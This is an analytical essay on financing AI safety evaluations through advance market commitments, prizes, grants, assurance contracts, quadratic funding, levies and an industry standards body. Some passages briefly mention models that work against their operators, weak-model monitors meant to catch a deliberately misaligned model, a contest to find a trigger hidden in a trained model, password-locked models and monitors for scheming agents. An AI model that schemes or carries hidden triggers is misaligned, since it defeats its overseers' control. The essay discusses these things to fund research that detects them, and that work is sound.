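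Kremer and colleagues add a political explanation. Companies with a product close to market lobby for an AMC with a specification that suits them, while researchers with an early idea have less to gain and less influence. Politicians have little reason to spend effort on a vaccine that may arrive after they leave office, even though an AMC costs almost nothing until it succeeds. One suggestion is to launch several AMCs together, so that a quick success can sustain support for those that will take longer.

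CGD proposes a permanent institution, which it calls an AMC bank, to write standard contracts, hold funders' money, arrange independent verification and make the payments. The World Bank did part of this for the pneumococcal vaccine, but many schemes are too small to justify their own trust fund or fall outside a development bank's mandate. CGD is appealing mainly to philanthropists with new fortunes from the AI boom. The proposal's author directs the Market Shaping Accelerator and so has an interest in seeing the list funded.

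A standing body could shorten the design work and make long-term commitments more credible, especially for funders that have never run such a scheme. It would help less with the size of the commitments or the politics of choosing what to buy. Someone would still have to write a sound specification for each product, and standard contracts are of limited help there. CGD has not settled who should host the body, and it expects the schemes already designed to go ahead without it.

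## Can an advance purchase commitment buy evaluation tools and safety research?

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have funded an advance market commitment (AMC) for AI safety, although several people have proposed one. CGD's August 2026 list of proposed schemes includes none for AI. Donors and governments have so far paid for evaluation tools mainly through grants, with a few small prizes and bounties. Because AMCs have no track record in this field, the case for one depends on whether a funder can describe the tool it wants and recognise a good one when it is delivered.

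### What the proposals would buy

The most concrete proposal, from Delaney's *AI safety prizes* (July 2026), is an AMC for hardware that would convert data centres to inference-only use, so that their chips could run existing AI models but not train new ones. Funders would promise to buy a set number of devices. Delaney also considers a prize for a single working prototype that meets targets for cost and quality. The prize would probably cost less, but it would give nobody a reason to set up a production line.

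Delaney thinks prizes are most promising for technology that helps outsiders check how companies use their AI chips, because engineers can specify it in detail. One example is a system for locating AI chips, which *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* includes in its call for proposals. Servers at chosen sites would exchange secure messages with Nvidia's chips, and the system would have to locate each chip to within roughly 100 to 500 kilometres. A tester could check the accuracy by placing chips at locations the supplier doesn't know. The call also asks for strong protection against faked locations, which is harder to write into a contract because the result depends on the attacker's skill and budget.

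Other proposals from 2026 more closely resemble the vaccine programme. Donors would publish a specification for a product, such as auditing software or a secure computing cluster, and pay part of the price whenever an AI developer used a product that met it. A comment under *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* mentions a group considering an AMC for AI safety credits. There is no agreed unit of safety for a credit to represent, whereas Frontier can count tons of carbon dioxide.

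Proposals for large prizes start at around $100 million for one difficult but easily understood goal. PulseAugur's *AI safety advocates propose prize money to spur innovation* summarises a LessWrong forum post proposing large rewards to attract people to problems such as the theft of model weights. Delaney discusses a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, payable only when a diverse panel of researchers agrees with high confidence that someone has solved it. However, Delaney doubts that one prize at the end is the best approach, because progress will probably come in many small steps. Proposed bounties are much smaller, at $50,000 to $500,000 for a specific piece of work such as a usable benchmark or an independent reproduction of a paper's main result.

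Delaney sees a financial advantage for donors whose wealth is growing with the AI industry, because they can keep prize money invested until someone wins it. A reader of the essay objected that this helps only if the donor expects a higher return than the people competing for the prize. For example, a team that needs $10 million today would accept $13.3 million in three years if its backers want 10 percent a year. A donor earning 30 percent a year could cover that by setting aside about $6.1 million now. But if the team's backers also want 30 percent, they will ask for $22 million, and the donor has to set aside the full $10 million. University researchers rarely have investments that lucrative to give up, so they might accept a smaller prize.

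### Matching the payment to the good

A funder can sensibly buy evaluation services by the run, because the price covers specialists' time and discourages frivolous requests. A promise to buy a set number of runs also lets an evaluator hire people before orders arrive.

Software is different because supplying another user costs almost nothing. Suppose ten large organisations each value a testing tool at $500,000 and 30 small ones each value it at $50,000. If the supplier charges $200,000, only the large organisations buy it. The supplier earns $2 million, and the small organisations miss out on $1.5 million of benefit. If a funder instead pays the supplier $2 million on delivery and releases the tool, the supplier earns the same and all 40 organisations can use it. The same reasoning applies to datasets that are safe to publish. The funder should also pay for maintenance, since a supplier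 already paid in full has little reason to fix next year's faults.

The contract needs to specify who owns the result and who may use it. When Anthropic offered to fund outside evaluations in 2024, The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* reported that it was unclear how the company would share its findings with the rest of the industry.

A held-out dataset cannot be released, and each run risks exposing its questions. Charging per run is therefore reasonable if the price is low enough that developers and governments still test the models that matter.

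Basic research is the poorest fit for an advance purchase commitment. Delaney doubts that anyone can describe a solution to the alignment problem, or even to a narrow part of it, precisely enough for a technical prize. Policy research has a similar difficulty, since judging whether an idea is good can be harder than coming up with it.

Some research problems do have checkable answers. AI control tries to limit the damage a model can do even if it is working against its operators. In this field, Delaney suggests rewarding teams that build a supervisor from a weak model. The supervisor would have to catch a stated share of the harmful actions of a stronger, deliberately misaligned model, within a fixed computing budget. In interpretability, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 contest to find the hidden trigger they had trained a model to react to. Entries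 were easy to judge because the organisers knew the answer.

A problem can stop being worth solving even if its solutions can be checked. Delaney gives the example of sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding recognisable concepts inside a model, which has become less popular. A prize for better sparse autoencoders could have kept teams working on them after the field had moved on. Prizes also discourage researchers from sharing early results and failed attempts, so several teams may repeat the same mistakes. This is a serious drawback for funding meant to create shared tools. Delaney proposes paying smaller prizes for partial results and informative failures, provided the teams publish them.

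Another reader of Delaney's essay proposed a prize with no specification. A jury would give $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in a given year. Ten successive juries would judge each of ten years, making 100 awards totaling $1 billion. The first payment would come in the second year and the last in the twentieth. This would reward unexpected discoveries, but a researcher would have to guess what a jury might value years later.

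Funders have mostly used grants for research they cannot specify in advance. The UK's Alignment Project is one example. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI is providing £5.6 million of the funding and that the first grants went to projects in eight countries.

### A contract for a biological-risk test suite

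Among types of infrastructure, an AMC looks most plausible for a held-out test suite. For example, a fund could offer up to $20 million for a confidential set of tasks that show whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. It would pay $5 million once two independent groups had replicated the suite's results, and then $200,000 for each of 75 evaluation runs. In this example, the supplier would spend $6 million on development and $50,000 on each run.

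The supplier earns $150,000 per run after costs. If the suite passes and the fund buys all 75 runs, the supplier earns $5 million plus $11.25 million from the runs, or $16.25 million in total. Since it spent $6 million on development, it breaks even on average if the chance of passing is 6 ÷ 16.25, or about 37 percent. That chance has to be higher if the fund buys fewer runs.

| Runs bought | Supplier's income after running costs | Chance of passing needed to break even |
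|---|---|---|
| 75 | $16.25 million | 37% |
| 40 | $11 million | 55% |
| 25 | $8.75 million | 69% |
| 10 | $6.5 million | 92% |
| 0 | $5 million | Loses money even if it passes |

A fund might have good reason to stop at 25 runs, for example if new models already answer every question. A cautious supplier would therefore want a guaranteed minimum number of runs or a larger payment on acceptance. If the fund pays $12.5 million on acceptance and $100,000 per run, the maximum is still $20 million and the break-even chance with 75 runs is still 37 percent. With 25 runs, it rises only to 44 percent. But the fund would pay $12.5 million on acceptance instead of $5 million, so accepting a bad suite would cost it much more.

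Waiting for payment also raises the chance of success a supplier needs. If the $5 million arrives after one year, the fund buys 25 runs in each of the next three years, and the supplier's investors want 10 percent a year, the supplier needs about a 46 percent chance of passing. For a university group without $6 million to spend, the fund could pay $3 million at the start and take the same amount off the acceptance payment. Ignoring the delay, the group would then risk $3 million to earn $13.25 million and would need only a 23 percent chance of success. If the work failed, the fund would lose its $3 million.

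Instead of using an AMC, the fund could pay the $6 million of development costs as a grant and then $50,000 for each run. If the chance of success is 37 percent, both approaches cost the fund about $7.4 million on average. At 70 percent, the average cost is $14 million for the AMC and about $8.6 million for the grant. The difference is the supplier's expected profit, which is hard to justify when the funder already knows a reliable supplier.

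The fund also has to decide who orders the runs. It could ask AI developers to pay the $50,000 running cost and add the other $150,000 itself, much as countries paid part of the price of the pneumococcal vaccine. But developers have reason to prefer lenient tests, so their willingness to pay would be weak evidence of this test's quality. Orders from a government institute or another independent evaluator would be better evidence.

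### Faults in existing benchmarks

It is harder to judge whether a test suite should be accepted than whether a vaccine should. In a vaccine trial, researchers can count how many infants fall ill. A test for biological weapons risk is meant to warn of harm before it happens, so researchers can't wait for the harm to occur to check whether the warnings were right. The closest substitute is an uplift study, which compares what people can do with and without an AI model's help. Such studies are slow, and some of the relevant laboratory work is too dangerous to attempt.

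Replication by two groups shows only whether both get the same score when they run the suite on the same model. Even then, two competent groups could get very different scores unless the contract fixes the model version, the surrounding software, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, cites work in which fine-tuning, or further training, raised GPT-4's performance by 26 percentage points. It also cites tests by the evaluation group METR in which OpenAI's o1-preview did much better after METR changed the software around the model.

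Widely used benchmarks have contained serious faults despite far more scrutiny than two replications would give them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems drawn from real software projects and checked by human programmers. Automated tests decide whether a model's solution works. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4 percent of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

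The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems that looked most suspicious, not to the whole benchmark. Even so, about 82 problems were faulty, which is at least 16 percent of the 500. Problems that seem too difficult are a good place to look for faults, because a problem that rejects correct answers is easily mistaken for one that is too hard.

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had errors on a similar scale. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, published a corrected version in June 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. Very few people can solve such problems, so very few can notice when the official answer is wrong.

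A benchmark's private questions can also reach the companies it is meant to test. FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, and leading models scored below 2 percent when the benchmark first appeared. OpenAI later reported 25 percent for its o3 model. Open Philanthropy's original version of the call notes that OpenAI ran that test itself, used much more computing power than earlier attempts and had access to the benchmark. This doesn't prove that OpenAI trained o3 on the questions, but the funder of a held-out suite would want to rule that out.

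### Writing an acceptance test

The same funder's call for capability evaluations shows what a specification might contain. Tasks should relate to a plausible route to catastrophe, require a model to work through many steps without help, and be difficult enough to take world-class experts days or longer. The creators should keep a representative set of questions private and measure whether models do better on the public ones. High scores should also correspond to real ability in the field, which researchers call construct validity. A funder can check some of these requirements by timing an expert or comparing public and private scores, but would have to judge construct validity largely by argument.

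A supplier could exploit this difference. Suppose the contract requires 200 tasks written by qualified biologists, scores below 30 percent from current models, and matching results from two groups. The supplier could write obscure trivia that no weapon-maker would need, or write 200 slight variations of one task. It could also try thousands of tasks on current models and keep the ones they happen to fail. A later model might then score much higher without being any more dangerous.

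Mistakes in the answer key would even help the supplier, because they lower every model's score. If 30 percent of the answers are wrong, a model that knows the correct answer to every question scores 70 percent. Both groups would use the same faulty key, so their results would still match. Even an honest supplier has little reason to look hard for errors that make the test difficult if it receives $5 million for a difficult test.

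Outside experts could catch many such errors by solving a sample of the tasks without seeing the answer key. If 10 percent of the tasks are faulty, a random sample of 20 will include no faulty tasks about 12 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for a sample of 50. At two days per task and an assumed $1,500 a day, checking 50 tasks costs $150,000, less than 1 percent of the contract. The SWE-bench audit is a reason to also check a sample of the tasks that strong models fail. The fund should choose both samples, since a supplier could otherwise offer its best work for inspection.

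The fund could check construct validity with models whose abilities it already knows. Researchers can train a password-locked model, which shows a skill only when the prompt contains a password. If a suite gives the model much the same score with and without the password, the suite is not measuring that skill. Funders would have to be careful using this method for evaluations of biological weapons skills, since the locked model would itself need dangerous knowledge.

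Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, uses a similar idea in a competition for interpretability tools that detect deceptive reasoning. The teams looking for deception compete against other teams and do not know beforehand what they will face. Suppliers find it harder to tailor a tool to an acceptance test when they do not know the cases in advance.

Using two replication groups reduces mistakes only if the groups make different ones. If both overlook the same faults, the second group adds cost and almost no protection. Suppose each group passes 90 percent of good suites and 30 percent of bad ones. If their errors are independent, both groups will pass 81 percent of good suites and 9 percent of bad ones. When half of the suites offered are bad, one in ten of those accepted will be bad, compared with one in four if a single group decides. Stricter acceptance also makes the contract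 less attractive to suppliers, who would now need about a 46 percent chance of building a good suite to break even, ignoring the chance of being paid for a bad one.

The fund could also hold back part of the money, for example by paying $3 million of the $5 million on acceptance and the rest a year later if independent users had found few errors. It could suspend payments for runs while the supplier repaired any faults, and pay a small reward to anyone who found a wrong answer. These terms would give the supplier a reason to keep checking its work after delivery.

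No specification will anticipate every poor test, so the judges need some power to reject a test suite that meets the specification but has no practical value. Suppliers may fear that the fund will use this power to avoid paying. Delaney adds that expert panels take more work and may reward entries that merely look good. A reasonable compromise is to publish the measurable requirements in full, limit the judges to stated grounds for rejection, and require them to explain their decision in writing.

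The judges also need to be independent of the companies whose models they will test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes public institutes, legally protected from AI developers' interests, that would build and maintain difficult tests and publish their methods. They would recruit leading specialists and pay them above the market rate if that rate is less than their work is worth to society. Such an institute could serve as the judge for an AMC. It could also build the suite itself, which would reduce the need for an AMC.

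### Bounties, prizes and grants

The UK AI Security Institute tried paying for finished evaluations in late 2024, on a much smaller scale than the $20 million contract. It wanted tests of what AI systems can do without supervision, such as whether a model could copy itself across the internet. It also offered to buy or license agent scaffolding, the software that helps a model plan, use tools and recover from errors. Applicants first submitted a design. If the institute selected it, they received £2,000 for computing costs and built the test with regular feedback. They earned the full bounty only if the result met the institute's criteria.

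The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 for each hour of development, or between £3,000 and £15,000 for a typical successful task. Those rates are closer to a contractor's fee than to a reward for risk, since someone who earns £150 an hour on success but has a 50 percent chance of rejection averages £75 an hour. Early design approval and feedback presumably improved the odds of success, and the £2,000 paid for some of the computing. The institute extended the deadline because interest was higher than expected. Its announcement gives the terms but predates the awards, so the number and quality of the tests it bought are still unknown.

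Coefficient Giving's 2025 call offered grants, typically of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. It covered difficult tests of dangerous capabilities, research on how to interpret evaluation results, and better ways to give outside testers access to models. Applicants could start with a form that took about an hour.

The non-profit Center for AI Safety offered prizes instead. Researchers had eleven months from March 2024 to submit a benchmark for AI safety, according to its *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement*. Schmidt Sciences supported the competition.

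| Scheme | Money offered | What a recipient had to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute bounty | £2,000 for computing, then usually £3,000–£15,000 per task | Deliver a test that met the criteria |
| Coefficient Giving call | Usually $200,000–$5 million per grant | Submit a convincing proposal |
| Center for AI Safety prizes | $250,000 in total, including prizes of $50,000 | Submit one of the best benchmarks |

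The grants have the clearest record of use, although that record is from an earlier call that the same funder issued in November 2023. Government institutes in the UK and the United States used benchmarks from that call, including LAB-Bench for biology research and Cybench for cybersecurity, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or exceeded human performance in two of LAB-Bench's five categories, so even a successful grant did not produce a lasting measure. No comparable AMC exists to show whether paying on delivery would have produced better tests, or produced them sooner.

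Larger rewards may not attract better entries. Austin, a commenter on *AI safety prizes*, thought that Open Philanthropy's well-funded essay prizes had worked less well than a blog's book-review contest that offered far less money. Austin thought it mattered more to seek out entrants, give them quick feedback and make it easy to take part. This is one person's impression, and writing an essay costs far less than the $6 million needed for the biological-risk suite. A supplier of that suite would care a great deal about the size of the payment, but early review and feedback, as in the UK bounty, would still help it avoid building something the fund would reject.

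A funder could compare grants and AMCs by publishing one specification for several test suites, then funding some suites with grants and others with AMCs. The same experts could check all the suites for errors without knowing how each was funded. This trial would be expensive if each suite cost as much as the biological-risk suite. For smaller tasks like those in the UK bounty, 20 contracts at £15,000 would cost £300,000, though the results might not apply to projects large enough to need outside investors.

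## How can several contributors commit without each waiting for the others?

A single rich donor could sign the $20 million contract for the biological-risk test suite. Sharing the cost among developers is harder, because each gains most if the others pay and it doesn't. The developers can make each pledge conditional on the others, or accept a formula or law that sets what each must contribute.

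### Conditional pledges

Under an assurance contract, nobody pays unless total pledges reach a stated threshold. The crowdfunding website Kickstarter uses this rule, charging backers only if their pledges reach the project's target by the deadline.

The open test suite from the earlier example costs $30 million and is worth $10 million to each of five developers. The supplier asks each developer for $7 million and starts work only if all five sign. If they do, each developer gains $3 million after paying, and the supplier makes a $5 million profit. If any developer refuses, the others keep their money, so no developer pays for a suite that a rival uses for free.

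The contract can still fail if developers doubt that the others will sign. Suppose each of the five developers has to spend $300,000 of its lawyers' and managers' time before it can sign, and gains $3 million only if the other four also sign. The effort is worthwhile only if the developer thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that they will. If all five think the chance is lower, none of them signs.

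### A bonus for signing

In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy called a dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who pledged if pledges fall short of the threshold. With a bonus of $0.5 million and all five signatures required, each developer faces these outcomes, in millions of dollars before legal costs.

| Other developers who sign | Gain from signing | Gain from refusing |
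|---|---|---|
| All 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 or fewer | 0.5 | 0 |

Signing is better in both rows, so a developer no longer needs to guess what the others will do. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. Signing is still better after the $300,000 of legal costs, since a signer ends up $200,000 ahead even if the deal fails. If all five developers reason this way, they all sign and the organiser never pays a bonus.

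The organiser takes a risk, because if four developers sign and the fifth refuses, it owes the four $2 million. It earns $5 million if the deal succeeds, so the offer is worth making only if the chance of success is above about 29 percent. The organiser should also deposit the $2 million beforehand, because developers have no reason to trust a bonus that may not be paid. The five developers have little reason to rig the contract. If one agreed to refuse so that all five could share the $2 million, each would get $400,000 but give up $3 million.

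A more likely problem is that the organiser misjudges what the suite is worth to developers. A developer that values it at $6 million loses $1 million if the deal succeeds and gains $0.5 million if it fails. It will sign in the hope of collecting the bonus only if it thinks the chance of success is below one in three.

Requiring all five signatures also gives every developer a veto. One might drop out because of a merger or a lawsuit that has nothing to do with the suite. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of being able to sign, the chance that all five can sign is 59 percent, but the chance that at least four can is 92 percent. An organiser might therefore prefer to go ahead with four.

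Four payments of $7 million total only $28 million, so the price would have to rise to $7.5 million. With the same bonus and a suite that anyone can use, the outcomes are as follows, in millions of dollars.

| Other developers who sign | Gain from signing | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| All 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2 or fewer | 0.5 | 0 |

If the other four sign, a developer now does better by refusing, because it gets the suite for free. Signing is therefore no longer always best, and the developers are again stuck over which four should pay. If they cannot coordinate and all sign with the same probability, that probability must be about 63 percent for none of them to gain by changing it. The deal then has a 38 percent chance of success, compared with 29 percent in the same calculation without a bonus. A larger bonus would raise the chance further, but above $2.5 million the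 signers would gain more from failure than from success.

Developers cannot free-ride if the suite is a held-out dataset and the supplier refuses to test the models of those that did not sign. A developer that does not sign then gets nothing in any row, so signing is again the dominant strategy, even with a threshold of four. This works only if the supplier keeps refusing, and once the suite exists it will be tempted to offer the fifth developer a discount. The contract should therefore forbid sales to latecomers below the price the signers paid.

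### Laboratory tests of the bonus

Economists have tested refund bonuses mainly in laboratory games, where participants decide whether to put small sums towards a shared project. Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas reported in 2017 that bonuses helped groups fund more of the projects worth funding. In the experiments in their 2021 paper with Tabarrok, *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, bonuses raised the rate of successful campaigns by 50 percent or more. Paying the bonus only to people who pledged early worked as well as offering it to everyone, and cost less.

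The result for early pledges is encouraging, since an organiser wants to prevent contributors from waiting to see what others do. But participants in a laboratory experiment are not rivals outside the game, whereas an AI developer might refuse a profitable contract because the suite would help a competitor even more. Large technology companies do not appear to have tried a dominant assurance contract for shared research, so its effect on them remains theoretical.

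### Matching and quadratic funding

An outside funder can also make joining cheaper by matching contributions. If a government adds $3 for every $1 a developer pays, a single developer can get the $30 million suite for $7.5 million and still gain $2.5 million. With the match, every developer becomes the kind of member Mancur Olson described, one that gains enough from a good to pay for it alone. But the match costs the government $22.5 million, and each developer would still prefer that another developer take the offer.

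Evidence from charitable fundraising suggests that offering to match donations increases giving, but that a more generous match may not increase it further. In a study published in 2007, the economists Dean Karlan and John List sent fundraising letters to about 50,000 past donors to an American non-profit. Offering a match raised the money received per letter by 19 percent, but offering $2 or $3 for each dollar donated did no better than offering $1. Companies with finance departments may respond more to the ratio than people who give small sums by post.

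Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl devised, makes the match depend on how many contributors support a project. If they give *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on up to *c*ₙ, the project receives

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

and the subsidy is the difference between that sum and what the contributors gave. Five contributions of $1 million have square roots that add up to 5 when the amounts are in millions, so the project receives $25 million, of which $20 million is subsidy. A single contribution of $5 million attracts no subsidy at all. Each row below starts with $5 million of private money.

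| Contributions | Project receives | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Five of $1 million | $25 million | $20 million |
| One of $4 million and four of $250,000 | $16 million | $11 million |
| Two of $2.5 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| One of $5 million | $5 million | 0 |

The formula offsets the incentive to free ride. When five developers give equal amounts, an extra dollar from one of them adds about five dollars to the project. Each receives a fifth of the total benefit, so each has reason to keep giving as long as an extra dollar of spending produces more than a dollar of benefit for the group. For the $30 million suite, $1.2 million from each of the five would be enough. If one stayed out, the other four would have to give $1.875 million each. Refusing still saves a developer $1.2 million, but that is far less than the $7 million it would save by avoiding a payment of that size.

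Someone has to provide the other $24 million. If the matching fund is smaller than the formula requires, the organiser usually scales every subsidy down, and contributors then have less reason to give. The formula also assumes that contributors are separate and act independently. A developer that passed off $5 million as five gifts of $1 million from different organisations would collect the $20 million subsidy. Contributors who give under their real names can also collude. Suppose five developers each have a favourite project, and each agrees to give $1 million to all five projects. Together they spend $25 million and draw $100 million in subsidy, even if each project is useful to only one of them.

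Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes using this method to distribute money from a compulsory government insurance scheme. Developers above a set level of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, based on experts' estimates of its risk. Developers and partner research institutions would propose safety projects, developers would contribute to the ones they wanted, and the government would add the quadratic subsidy from the fees. Less risky models would mean lower fees, so developers would have a reason to fund research that reduced the risk, and Trout thinks projects would therefore need little vetting.

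That seems optimistic for an industry with so few contributors. Fake identities are easier to detect among five well-known companies than among thousands of internet users, but secret agreements are also easier to reach. Developers might also prefer research that makes the experts think better of their models over research that could uncover new dangers. Trout acknowledges that the mechanism needs defences against collusion and fraud, and more empirical testing. The scheme's main attraction is that the compulsory fees would fund the subsidy, so no developer could avoid paying in.

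### The AI Safety Fund

The industry's existing pool is much simpler. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded that year. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) puts initial funding at more than $10 million from the four companies and four philanthropic contributors: Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. According to a footnote, the Packard Foundation intended to contribute but had not yet formally committed money. The announcement does not break the total down by contributor or make any pledge conditional on the others.

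The fund's main purpose was to pay independent researchers for new ways of evaluating AI models and for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, was its first administrator. An advisory committee of independent experts, AI company experts and experienced grant-makers was to support the institute. The Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) adds that it would draw on the technical expertise of the Forum's member companies.

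The fund began making grants in April 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. It invited further proposals late that year, and the last of those calls closed in January 2025. In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund.

The second round of grants came in December 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who received over $5 million in total, an average of roughly $460,000. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is studying the cybersecurity risks of agents that use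 computers.

By August 2026 the fund had made no further round of grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page describes it as a "$10 million+" initiative, the same size as at its launch, and lists the same contributors, with Schmidt Sciences in place of Eric Schmidt. The remaining money is for narrowly defined projects on urgent problems, but the page does not give the balance. In 2023 the companies had expected other partners to add to the fund. Any such additions were either not disclosed or too small to change the fund's public description.

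The fund shows that rival developers can pool money and pay outsiders to produce shared tools. But it has been very small. Its entire publicly stated sum would cover a third of the $30 million suite, and the companies had no obligation to replenish it as their own spending grew.

### A levy on capital spending

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggested that each leading company pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending (money for long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips) on general-purpose AI development into a common assessment fund. Contributions would grow automatically with that spending. They thought the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding the AI Safety Fund, and that philanthropists could add to it.

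Under their plan, the fund would choose and pay third-party evaluators, so no evaluator would depend for its fee on the company it was testing. An experiment with centrally paid environmental auditors in India offers some support for this idea. The fund would also set minimum qualifications, approve evaluation methods, and rotate evaluators so that none worked with the same company for too long.

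Koivula and Tlaie estimated that each company would pay $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Those sums were out of date within a year. After the first quarter of 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a total of about $725 billion in 2026. At 0.05 percent of that, the four would pay $363 million, an average of about $91 million each. By July, Fortune was reporting that Amazon alone planned to spend about $220 billion, which would make its contribution $110 million.

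These figures are upper limits because they count each company's whole capital budget. Amazon's includes warehouses, and all four companies build data centres for ordinary cloud services as well as AI. Koivula and Tlaie define the base as spending related to general-purpose AI development, though their dollar estimate seems to use total capital spending. If half of the $725 billion met their definition, the levy would raise $181 million. Companies would also have to agree on how to classify a data centre used sometimes to train new models and sometimes to answer customers' questions.

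A narrower problem with the base is that OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. Rent is an operating cost, so two of the most advanced developers could owe very little while the cloud companies paid for the chips. A fairer base would count the cost of computing power used for AI development, whether owned or rented. Trout's insurance fee avoids this problem because it depends on the computing power used in each training run, but it requires somebody to measure every large run.

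A levy of only about 0.004 percent on the $725 billion base would raise $30 million for testing. Getting companies to join is harder. Koivula and Tlaie call on companies to commit to the fund but do not propose a law that would make them pay. Their formula sets how much each member owes, but a company can still save tens of millions of dollars by staying out. The companies could add an assurance clause that makes the levy due only when all the largest developers have signed. This would protect willing companies from paying alone, but it would also let any one of the largest developers block the fund.

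### A standards body paid for by the industry

US brokerage firms already pay into a compulsory pool. It funds the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Each firm's fees depend partly on its revenue and staff numbers. US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a broker that refuses to pay can't stay in business.

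In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He writes that it would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to pay for skilled staff and computing power. He gives no budget and no formula for dividing the cost. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Developers of the most advanced models would at first submit them for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

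Such a body would also build shared safety infrastructure. Hassabis expects it to consult the developers when creating its first tests, and later to create its own held-out tests. He suggests updating the tests about every three months at first. With a permanent income, the body could replace tests that are no longer useful more easily than a fund that has to raise money again each time.

The proposal quickly gained support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports endorsements from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and favourable comments from OpenAI's Sam Altman and from Elon Musk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release (*AI godfathers converge on regulations*, Axios, 2026). Taxpayers would presumably bear more of the cost of such an agency. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg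 reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, under which the SEC would have supervised the new body (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a later report by The Information that the three companies now plan to proceed without government oversight, after a draft executive order that would have provided it failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies hope to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan's outlet had not verified the report,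 which relies on unnamed sources.

According to the accounts Stan cites, the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are still unknown. Without a law behind it, the body would be funded like FINRA but would lack FINRA's power to collect the money. A developer that disliked a test result or a fee could leave and keep selling its models. The other members might discourage leaving by persuading insurers or large customers to require certification.

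By mid-October the White House and several leading companies had also released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary document that charts a path towards self-regulation. Such a commitment does not stop a developer from relying on tests that others have paid for.

### Antitrust law

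Rivals that pool money have to be careful not to break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Paying jointly for a safety test is unlikely to be illegal in itself, though the details of a pool can still create legal problems. US courts usually weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition, and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages for ventures that notify the government.

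The developers might use the pool to bargain as a single buyer. If all five refuse to pay more than $5 million each for the $30 million suite, the supplier cannot cover its costs and has nobody else to sell to. An organiser can reduce this risk by writing the assurance contract itself and offering it to each developer separately. Excluding non-signers also looks worse if the existing members control who may sign, because they could deny a new competitor the certificate its customers expect. Letting any developer join on published terms would help prevent this.

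Developers could also learn too much about each other's plans. A testing body that receives models 30 days before release knows when each company will launch its next product. In September 2026, Musk called for AI companies to test each other's models before release, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Employees of one developer would then see a rival's unreleased product. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run their fund, partly to deal with antitrust concerns, and it could keep confidential material from the contributors.

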